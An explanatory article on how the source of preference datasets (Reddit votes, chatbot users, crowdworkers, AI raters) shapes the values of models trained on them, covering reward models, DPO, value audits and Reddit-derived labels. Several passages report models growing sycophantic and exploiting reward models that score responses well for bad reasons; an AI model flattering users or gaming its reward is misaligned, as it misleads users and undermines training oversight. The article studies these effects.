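# How the source of a preference dataset shapes the values of the models trained on it

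## What a preference dataset is and how a model learns from it

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more candidate responses and a label recording which response is better. Developers of language models use these datasets late in training, once a model can write fluent text, to make its answers more like the ones people prefer. The labels may come from Reddit upvotes, votes by chatbot users, judgements by paid workers or specialists, or grades from another AI model. These raters differ in which answers they rate highly, so a model's behaviour can depend on whose judgements its developers used.

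UltraFeedback, a popular dataset labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4, contains a simple pair of responses to the prompt "Please forget all prior prompts. Respond with OK." One response is "OK." The other is "Sure, I can do that. How can I assist you today?" GPT-4 gave the first a 10 and the second a 2, which *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) lists among the widest margins in the dataset. The label records that GPT-4 preferred the first response, but not why. A model trained on this pair alone might learn to follow instructions to the letter, to be brief, or to stop offering help. Other pairs can rule out some of those lessons if their responses differ in the right ways.

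Almost any rater would agree about that pair, but other pairs are harder to judge. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces the subject with two responses to the question of whether a hot dog is a sandwich. One says yes, because meat in a split roll is a sandwich, and the other says it depends on individual beliefs and adds emojis. No fact settles which is better. Whoever labels the pair nudges the model towards committing to an answer or towards hedging, and towards or away from emojis. Much preference data is like this. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training language models describes preferences as the tool for cases without a correct answer, such as choosing between two poems about an optimistic goldfish.

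### How the pairs come about

Movva and colleagues write the process that generates a dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(p) · Pr(rA, rB | p) · Pr(y | rA, rB, p)

Here p is the prompt, rA and rB are the two responses, and y is the label. Someone takes a prompt from a source such as a forum or a chat log, or asks a worker to write one. People or language models then write candidate responses, and a rater compares them. The vertical bars mean "given". The label depends on the candidates because the rater can judge only those, so if both take the same side on immigration, the rater cannot favour the other side.

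The design of the rating screen also affects the label. An early Anthropic interface used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, which forced raters to favour one response. Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, let voters declare a tie. Most of this detail is lost before training because, as Lambert notes, almost everyone reduces the ratings to a chosen response and a rejected one. Some pairs need no rater. A correct solution to a maths problem is preferred to an incorrect one, and a few lines of code can check whether a response followed an instruction to use only lowercase letters.

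### Five sources of labels

Forum upvotes are the cheapest source, because readers cast them anyway and researchers turn them into labels afterwards. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) holds 385,000 comparisons of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that a comment counts as preferred in SHP if it was posted later than the one it is compared with but scored higher. This rule stops older comments from winning only because more people had time to see them.

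Chatbot users vote on replies to their own questions. The main public example is Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. For *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on 34,269 comparisons from Arena's 2024 data.

Crowdworkers compare responses for pay. The standard example is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, short for "helpful and harmless" and "reinforcement learning from human feedback". For its harmlessness part, workers tried to get harmful replies from a model and then picked the less harmful of two replies, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024).

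Some preference datasets use experts to judge answers in subjects or languages they know well. One example is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human comparisons across many tasks and languages.

AI models can label far more pairs than any human workforce, and they sometimes follow written principles when they do. In UltraFeedback, the best-known early example, GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10 (*VPO*, 2024). Dataset builders then paired high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones.

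These datasets are hard to compare because they differ in more than their raters. Reddit users wrote both the questions and the responses in SHP. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers who were sometimes trying to provoke bad behaviour wrote the prompts, and a language model wrote the responses. If a model trained on SHP turns out chattier than one trained on HH-RLHF, the cause could be any of the three factors in the formula (the prompts, the responses or the raters). To isolate the effect of the rater pool (the people or models whose judgements become the labels), a study would have to hold the prompts and responses fixed.

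### Turning labels into scores

Before preference training, developers usually run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the raw model. SFT teaches the model to imitate example answers by raising the probability it assigns to each answer given its prompt. Preference training then starts from the resulting model, usually called the "reference model".

The classic next step is to train a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number for a response instead of predicting the next word. Human raters could never score the millions of responses that a training run generates, so the reward model stands in for them. It learns its scores from the labels by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. Under this assumption the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

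Pr(rA beats rB) = σ(R(p, rA) − R(p, rB)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

R is the score, or reward. When the scores are equal, each response wins half the time. A gap of about 0.41 corresponds to winning 60% of the time, and a gap of 2.2 to winning 90%. To find scores that fit the data, developers minimise this loss over all the pairs, with r⁺ for the chosen response and r⁻ for the rejected one:

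−log σ(R(p, r⁺) − R(p, r⁻))

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected one well above the chosen one. When raters disagree about two responses, widening the score gap in favor of the majority's choice lowers the loss on pairs where that choice won and raises it on the rest. The total loss is lowest when the predicted share of wins for each response equals its share in the data.

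Reducing raters' preferences to a single number loses a lot of information. The fitted gap is the same whether sixty raters out of a hundred firmly hold a view that the other forty reject, or all hundred are nearly indifferent and lean slightly one way. This is a problem in real datasets. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a figure that raters in HH-RLHF disagree with each other 37% of the time, though it notes that much of this disagreement is probably noise.

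### Turning scores into a different model

With a reward model in hand, developers can use reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become likelier. The objective has two parts:

maximise: average of R(p, r) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

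Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. A large β keeps the model close to the reference model.

The penalty is there because the reward model only roughly approximates what people want, and a language model trained only to maximize its scores will find responses that score well for bad reasons. Without the penalty, the best strategy is also to put all probability on the single top-scoring response to each prompt, so answers that a minority of raters preferred disappear. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this "preference collapse".

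With the penalty, the objective has an exact solution:

π(r | p) = π₀(r | p) · exp(R(p, r) / β) / Z(p)

The new probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled by Z(p) so that the probabilities sum to one. Lambert derives this in *Lecture 6* of the same course by rewriting the objective as a KL divergence between π and the right-hand side, plus a constant. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, so the best π is the right-hand side. The result still depends on the reference model, so a response with zero probability under π₀ stays at zero however high its reward.

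*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turned this solution into a shortcut, usually called DPO. If the best model follows from the reward, then the reward can also be worked out from the model: it equals β · log(π/π₀), plus a term in Z(p). That extra term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

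−log σ( β · log[π(r⁺|p) / π₀(r⁺|p)] − β · log[π(r⁻|p) / π₀(r⁻|p)] )

The loss falls as the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference model, increases compared with the rejected response's. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The drawback is that it learns from a fixed set of responses, whereas PPO keeps scoring new ones that the model generates.

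### How a 60% preference can become 87%

Suppose raters see many pairs of answers in which one answer has some trait, such as flattery, and the other lacks it, and they choose the answer with the trait 60% of the time. Suppose also that only this trait affects an answer's reward.

The odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so under Bradley–Terry the trait adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 to the reward. The exact solution multiplies the odds of the trait by exp(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β), which is about 58 at β = 0.1. If 10% of the reference model's answers had the trait, the odds rise from 1:9 to about 6.4:1, so about 87% of the new model's answers have it.

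Slocum and colleagues proved the general version for two competing answers and found that published work mostly sets β between 0.01 and 0.1. In their example, 80% of a population prefers one answer, and at β = 0.1 the trained model gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. In the flattery example, a preference of just 52% at the same β would still double the trait, from 10% of answers to about 20%. At β = 1, the original 60% preference would raise it only to 14%. Developers normally tune β for performance, but it also determines how much training amplifies a slight majority preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes that errors in combining raters' views can look minor in the reward model and become serious once training optimises against it.

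The starting rate also matters. A trait in 0.1% of the reference model's answers would reach only about 5%, despite the same 58-fold increase in its odds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that under gentle optimisation, sycophancy (endorsing a user's false belief) grows if sycophantic answers earn a higher average reward than corrections. Under strong optimisation, the average may not predict the outcome, because a few sycophantic answers with extremely high scores can outweigh all the others. The worked example leaves out this effect because it gives every answer with the trait the same bonus.

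Real training usually stops well short of the exact solution. The formula lets the probabilities for each prompt take any value, but a real model has one set of weights for all prompts and a limited number of training steps. Shapira and colleagues point out that PPO comes near the optimum only when a sufficiently flexible model trains almost to convergence. For DPO, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) calculated how often a perfectly trained model would give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, then compared existing models with that figure. Many fell short by 19 to 59 percentage points. It also found that DPO rarely corrected a ranking that the reference model had wrong.

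DPO can also make the chosen response less likely. Its loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so the loss can still fall as long as the rejected response loses probability faster. Lambert shows this happening in a training run with a small Olmo model. The lost probability goes to text that no rater compared. For all these reasons, the 87% is a poor forecast for any particular model. It better describes where the objective pushes a model if the labels contain a 60% leaning and nothing else interferes.

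### Values and imprints

Preference data can affect a model's habits, such as flattery, and also its values. Here, a model's values are the normative considerations and stances that appear in its answers to questions with no purely factual answer. This definition does not depend on what, if anything, the model believes.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 550 questions on 11 topics. Each question calls for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than a fact, such as the current immigration rate. The researchers sampled five answers to each question from a model, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Averaging those probabilities gives three numbers per topic, which the researchers could track over the course of training. On a sample of 100 answers,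 two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time. The method measures which side a model takes but not its reasons, which can differ between two models that oppose the same policy.

An imprint is a lasting change in a model's values or habits that can be traced to the data it was trained on. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, meets both conditions reasonably well. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter version agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after its DPO stage as before, and that the change persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. To trace the cause, the researchers retrained the model on separate parts of the DPO data and found that pairs judged by a GPT model produced less sycophancy than pairs built by a different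 method.

Other differences between models that look like effects of preference data originate earlier in training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The researchers found the same contrast in the underlying language models before any preference training. Differences can also come from SFT. Bhatia and colleagues found that it set most of a model's values and that preference training seldom changed them much.

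### Preference data in current training

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) uses published recipes to trace how quickly the role of preference data in training has changed. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT used SFT, then a reward model, then PPO, and the final stage relied on human comparisons. By late 2024, the open Tülu 3 recipe used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems and code with tests. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made that kind of reinforcement learning the main part of training. Several 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4, were built by training specialist models and then distilling them into one.

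Tasks need no rater when a program can check whether the answer is right. Training on these tasks often omits the KL penalty too. Lambert discusses the usual explanation, which is that a reward based on ground truth does not encourage over-optimisation as a learned reward model does. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, developers now often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work.

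Some developers still use preference training, but sometimes for a different purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents it mainly as a way to make the model more capable than SFT alone can, and less as a way to match human values. In about 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen response and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer would be better and did not judge individual answers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2, both from late 2025, also use forms of DPO. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineering resources to get more out of other approaches.

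## What a dataset can and cannot record, and how its contents are audited

Raters judge only the responses they are shown, so a label can fail to record what they would have liked. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a model offers four secular replies, a religious rater still has to pick one, and the dataset records another vote for a secular reply.

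Under the Bradley–Terry model, more labelling cannot reveal how much raters value a feature if the two responses in every pair have it equally. Suppose a response's score includes a term w·f, where f is how religious the response is and w is how much raters like that. The difference between the two scores, which determines the probability of each label, then contains w·(fA − fB). If both responses are equally religious, this term is zero whatever the value of w, so the label provides no information about w. A reward model trained on such pairs will still score religious answers, but those scores will come from its earlier training or from other features that accompany religion in the data.

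Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature on which the two responses differ, so a label could favour one side of it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response the raters chose. Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and responses, so a dataset's makers can check them before paying any raters.

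### How narrow the usual choices are

Zhang and colleagues compared what people prefer with what models normally write. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and picked the best of four responses. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers chose the other three to vary in the values they expressed, with one at each end of a scale and one in the middle.

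Most of the prompts used one of two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. Averaging each person's choices gave their position on both scales. People varied widely within every country, but the countries looked much alike. The researchers suspect this is because the prompts were so ordinary.

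They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell. In English, nearly every model gave secular-rational and self-expressive answers. Only 41% of people scored at least as far in those directions as the lowest-scoring models. Making a model's word choice more random did not reliably widen the range of answers. Changing the language sometimes did, since some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

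The 41% figure probably overstates the mismatch. It excludes every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The researchers excluded these cases because the default usually gave people a second option on the same side of the scale. Including them shifts people's scores towards self-expression, although many still lean towards survival values and the balance between traditional and secular-rational values hardly changes. Some respondents may also have picked an answer for its style rather than its values.

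When a model in the study wrote four independent answers to a prompt, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. In the other sets, a rater who wanted such an answer could not choose one.

### Asking for different answers

Zhang and colleagues propose "negatively correlated sampling", in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar responses less likely to be included. They do this by asking one model to write all four responses together and telling it that they should "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

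To test whether this affects trained models, they took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset about values and controversial subjects, and prepared three versions of the responses. GPT-4o labelled every version by choosing the response that best expressed one particular value. Only the responses changed between versions, so their effect could be isolated from that of the prompts and the rater, which usually vary between datasets as well.

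The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT and DPO. Each figure is how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the favoured value more than the original model did, so 50% means no change.

| Value the labels favoured | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, deliberately diverse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
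| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

A rater who consistently favoured traditional values had no effect on the model when the responses being rated came from ordinary sampling. Taking the responses from 21 models helped only a little, because those models mostly favour similar values. Diverse responses made even the values that models already express easier to teach, since a rater's choice between two equally secular answers is nearly random.

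GPT-4o both chose the labels and graded the results, and it agreed with the researchers' own judgements only 78% to 86% of the time, depending on the scale. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn GPT-4o's idea of traditional values. That is enough to compare ways of sampling, but it is weaker evidence about any human population. The remedy also did not work with every method. Putting examples of preferred answers in the 8-billion-parameter model's prompt, instead of training it, did not move it towards survival values. In one DPO run, a larger model collapsed into counting or endless repetition until the researchers raised β from 0.05 to 0.2.

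They then built a full dataset, Community Alignment, with this kind of sampling. A data-labelling company hired 3,603 annotators, separate from the survey respondents, in the same five countries at $28 to $90 an hour. The annotators made 233,319 comparisons, about two thirds of them in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four responses came from the request for diverse values and the fourth was Llama's default. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses, so researchers can see how much raters disagree about the same material. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

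The prompts also limit what this dataset can record. Annotators wrote some of them, and Llama wrote the rest under instructions to avoid politics, health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Views on those subjects can enter the data only if an annotator raised the subject. All the annotators also needed some English, whatever language they worked in.

### Finding the preferences in a finished dataset

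A developer could train a reward model on an existing dataset to find out what the dataset would teach a model, but a reward model outputs scores without reasons. Movva and colleagues designed their three-step method, also called What's In My Human Feedback?, to recover the reasons without deciding in advance what to look for.

The first finds the ways in which paired responses differ. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. Nobody can read the resulting numbers directly, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses each difference into a few active features and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder for each dataset has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature is positive if the first response has more of some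 quality and negative if the second does.

The second step names the features. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes what separates the responses, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model then applies that description to 300 other pairs. If its answers do not correlate with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature. Neither step uses the labels, so together they list the dataset's measurable preferences.

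The third step brings in the labels, using a logistic regression for each feature:

Pr(rA is chosen) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the data. The length term is needed because raters often prefer longer answers, and without it any feature common in long answers would look popular. If b is clearly different from zero, the feature counts as an expressed preference. The researchers convert b into a change in win rate, such as "15 points more likely to win with emojis".

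One of their tests compared how well the features alone predict the labels with how well a reward model trained on the same data does. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, which is a lot for about four active features per pair. The share ranged from 93% on Chatbot Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF. On HH-RLHF, about half of the reward model's advantage disappears when embeddings replace the text, before the autoencoder is applied. A list of preferences for that dataset therefore leaves out most of what made its labels predictable.

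Another test used the explanations that Community Alignment's annotators had written, which the method never saw. A language model matched 60.4% of 5,000 explanations to at least one of the pair's active features, against 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The matching rules ignored direction, so a feature described as "does not discuss AI" would match an explanation from an annotator who enjoyed the discussion of AI. The test is therefore good evidence that the method finds the subjects annotators cared about, but weaker evidence that it gets their opinions right. Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful for understanding what people prefer.

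The method finds correlations, so it cannot establish that a feature caused anyone's choice. The main regression examines one feature at a time and controls only for length. If answers with bullet points also tend to be more accurate, the regression attributes the effect of accuracy to the bullet points. This is a serious problem for learning what the raters value, but less of one for predicting what a model will learn, because a reward model can pick up the same accidental correlation.

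### PRISM and Community Alignment

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Comparing PRISM with Community Alignment shows how much the sampling of responses can matter. Both datasets were collected by asking people to talk to a model about "something important to you or that represents your values".

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values, and two on something that people around them would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. The highest-rated model then continued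 the conversation, offering two responses per turn. These were more alike than the opening answers, and their scores were closer together. The dataset also links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, which includes a statement of their values in their own words. The sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

PRISM records in detail who its raters were, but it may capture few of their disagreements about values. Movva and colleagues found that its responses differed mainly in style, tone, and whether the model engaged with the question at all. On abortion or religion, for example, one answer might provide information while the model declined to comment in the other. Declining to express an opinion on a controversial topic lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points, and asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8. Participants wanted the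 model to engage and stay balanced. Judging from these features, participants with firm views on abortion could rarely choose between an answer that supported their views and one that opposed them.

In Community Alignment, the responses were more consistent in style than in PRISM but varied in content. One response would emphasise environmental sustainability and another luxury, or one would be optimistic and another critical of society. Movva and colleagues think the sampling explains the contrast, because PRISM drew independent answers from many models while Community Alignment asked one model for diverse values. That is plausible, but the datasets also differed in other ways. Kirk and colleagues told PRISM's models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for differences in substance, and a third of PRISM's conversations were about controversies. The audit also removed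 non-English prompts, which made up most of Community Alignment.

Asking a model for responses with diverse values can lead it to insert values where they do not belong. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, probably because Llama had raised the subject where it was irrelevant. When a beginner asked for help building a website, the rejected response began with the environmental impact of having one, and someone who wanted an outfit for a formal event received a lecture on sustainable fashion. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels could nevertheless learn to mark down sustainability even when a user asks about it. Responses need to differ in their values and also be good answers to the prompt, or the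 labels will mix annotators' views of the values with their views of the answers' quality.

### Counting values

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) built their list of values from published research rather than from the data. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for work on "human value" and grouped what they found into seven categories. Five researchers then assigned one category to each of 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF. They agreed well on a trial set of 200, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The team used the labeled examples to train a classifier that was right about 80% of the time. They ran it on all of HH-RLHF and on two other datasets, WebGPT Comparisons (answers that an OpenAI model wrote with the help of web searches) and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM (instructions with answers from GPT-4).

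Values to do with information dominated all three. The table shows the two largest categories in HH-RLHF and the smallest.

| Category | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4-LLM | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 78.17% | 66.56% | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 5.67% | 26.45% | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 0.04% | 0.17% | 1.76% | 1.76% |

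Obi and colleagues conclude that civic and social values are badly underrepresented, and worry about models trained on such data being used in medicine or law enforcement. The last two columns suggest a more modest reading. Chosen and rejected responses have almost identical profiles, so the categories mostly describe what people were talking about and give almost no information about what the raters preferred. For example, the wisdom and knowledge category includes a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel, and the justice and rights category includes a question about how to buy a slave, to which the assistant had replied only "Are you sure you want to do that?"

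The design makes this outcome likely. The classifier received the prompt and response together, and the two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are the same up to the final reply. It also processed at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so in longer conversations the input may have been cut off before the final reply. The team analysed only the first answer in each WebGPT Comparisons pair and a single answer to each Alpaca GPT-4-LLM instruction. Value Imprint can still show that a dataset hardly touches on a subject, which is useful to know because raters cannot express a view on a subject that never comes up. An audit has to compare the responses with each other to measure the value gap, which is how far chosen and rejected responses differ in the values they express.

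### Written rules and reward models

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) infers written principles from preference labels, reversing Constitutional AI, in which a language model labels responses according to written principles. A language model compares the two responses in a pair, sees which was preferred, and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The software groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, and has a model apply each remaining rule across the dataset. It scores each rule by the number of labels the rule reproduces minus the number it gets wrong, and the highest-scoring rules become the "constitution".

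Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of human comparisons, after reversing every label. GPT-4o on its own agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on pairs it had not seen, so the rules had captured part of a preference that differed from the model's own choices. With the original labels, a constitution brought no improvement because GPT-4o already agreed with most of them. The method is therefore hard to check on datasets where the model's choices already match the raters'. Findeis and colleagues add that different constitutions may fit the same labels equally well, and that none of them necessarily describes the raters' actual reasons. The rules also tend to be general. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, 28 of 50 rules from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted the labels, compared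 with 43 of 50 features from their own method, and the rules missed specific patterns such as the dislike of sustainability.

These methods all examine only the dataset. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examine what a reward model has learned. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label every HH-RLHF response for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone, and then calculated how much each feature added to a reward model's score. They compared two versions of a small open model, one trained on three other datasets and one trained on those plus HH-RLHF. Harmlessness lowered a response's score by 0.85 in the first version and raised it by 2.09 in the second, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

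Even after training on HH-RLHF, the reward model gave the rejected response the higher score in 26% of pairs. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance", but faulty labels may explain part of it. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human label 86% of the time where both versions of the reward model had matched that label, but only 34% of the time where neither had. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model were trained separately, yet they tended to reject the same labels. This may be because careless raters chose the wrong response, or because the two models make similar mistakes.

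SEAL cannot distinguish between those explanations, and its list of features is fixed in advance, so it would miss an unexpected pattern like the one about sustainability. Some of the marks also changed when a different language model assigned them. Revel and colleagues warn of circularity when language models assess language models. The concern also applies to the methods of Findeis and Movva, which rely on a language model to put preferences into words and so may miss a difference that people notice but the model does not detect.

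## Upvotes on forums such as Reddit and Stack Exchange

Reddit users upvote a comment to push it up the page for other readers. They need not have compared it with other comments or read the rest of the thread. Researchers make the comparison afterwards by taking two comments under the same post and treating the one with the higher score as the preferred response. The labels are therefore guesses about what a crowd would have chosen. Their accuracy depends on whether the researchers can separate readers' tastes from everything else that raises a score.

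To build the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford looked for subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) with at least 100,000 subscribers, where people ask questions and value helpful answers that have some objective basis. They chose 18, but just over half of the preference pairs come from only four: r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind, and three subreddits on engineering, cooking and baking. r/AskHistorians and r/AskSocialScience together supply less than 2%.

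### From votes to labels

To offset the head start that early comments get, SHP includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment is also the later one. (One line of the dataset's documentation states this backwards, but the explanation and the recorded time differences confirm it.) Suppose someone posts a question at noon and four people reply:

| Comment | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12:05 | 120 |
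| B | 12:40 | 45 |
| C | 14:00 | 60 |
| D | 18:00 | 8 |

Ranking the four comments by score alone would label all six possible pairs. SHP's rule keeps only C over B, because C scored higher despite being posted 80 minutes later. A may have outscored the others because it was better or because it was posted earlier. The scores don't show which, so the rule discards those pairs.

C may still have had other advantages over B, such as appearing at a busier hour or picking up a few early votes that attracted more. The rule also means that the first comment in a thread can never be the chosen response and the last can never be the rejected one. If early replies tend to be shorter than later ones, for example, a reward model could learn to give short answers lower scores.

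In *PrefPalette* (2025), Li, Sclar and colleagues trained models to predict votes in 45 subreddits, and the results give some idea of how much timing matters. A model that saw only the post and the comments picked the higher-scoring comment 80.9% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a model that also received information about timing.

Labels also discard the size of the gap between two scores. *VPO* reproduces an SHP thread in which someone asks whether other people cut the sugar in recipes. A comment about how sugar balances the rich ingredients in a cheesecake got 101 votes, and three others got 15, 14 and 9. With ordinary labels, 101 against 9 counts the same as 15 against 14. The paper's remedy is to train the model towards an estimated probability instead of a certain win:

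Pr(first comment preferred) = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the two vote counts, and c stops small counts from producing extreme estimates. With c = 1, the estimate is 91% for 101 votes against 9 and 52% for 15 against 14. In the first case, the formula treats the votes as if 110 people had each chosen between the two comments. Reddit users can upvote both, so the 91% is only a rough guide to how strongly readers preferred one.

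Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a simpler filter that keeps only pairs where one score is at least twice the other. They tried this on cooking questions, using at most five pairs per post, and the resulting model made better predictions on all but the most lopsided pairs. The limit per post matters because a thread with 50 comments has 1,225 possible pairs, and the same comment can appear in many of them. SHP's 385,563 labels therefore represent far fewer separate judgements.

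Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, also lets the person who asked a question mark one answer as accepted. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from Anthropic, scored each answer as log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus one point if the asker had accepted it. Answers with negative votes got −1. Pairing answers with different scores produced 5.8 million training pairs.

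Under this formula, answers with 12 and 20 upvotes both score 4, so they cannot form a pair. If the asker accepted the answer with 12, its score rises to 5 and it becomes the preferred one. The asker's opinion then outweighs eight votes, which is reasonable if the asker tried the solution and it worked. The method has no timing rule, so early answers keep their advantage. The paper describes no such rule for its 1.1 million Reddit pairs either.

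The Anthropic researchers used these pairs to prepare a reward model for later training on other comparisons. When they trained it only to predict which response had won, it usually did worse on the later tasks than a model with no such preparation. They solved this problem by also training it to imitate the winning responses. They hypothesize that predicting the winner alone encourages a model to learn superficial cues, such as length.

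### Who votes, and on what

According to Stanford's documentation, Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. The documentation has no demographic breakdown by subreddit, and Reddit does not release individual votes, so, unlike with PRISM, researchers cannot tell who preferred what.

The questions are not typical of Reddit either. Ethayarajh and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit and searched for similar ones, which favours questions that many people enjoyed reading.

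Moderators remove some comments before researchers collect the data, so those comments never appear in the dataset, even as the less preferred answer in a pair. r/AskHistorians supplies only 3,541 pairs, while r/AskEngineers supplies 62,888, although the researchers set the same limit on posts for both. Strict moderation may be part of the reason, since r/AskHistorians moderators expect answers to cite sources. A model trained on the remaining history answers would learn from few examples of what the moderators rejected.

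SHP narrows the range further by including only comments with a score of at least 2. Comments start at 1, so even the rejected responses had more upvotes than downvotes. The dataset shows which of two approved comments readers liked more, but it contains little about what they find unacceptable. Its creators say it is not intended for training models to avoid harm.

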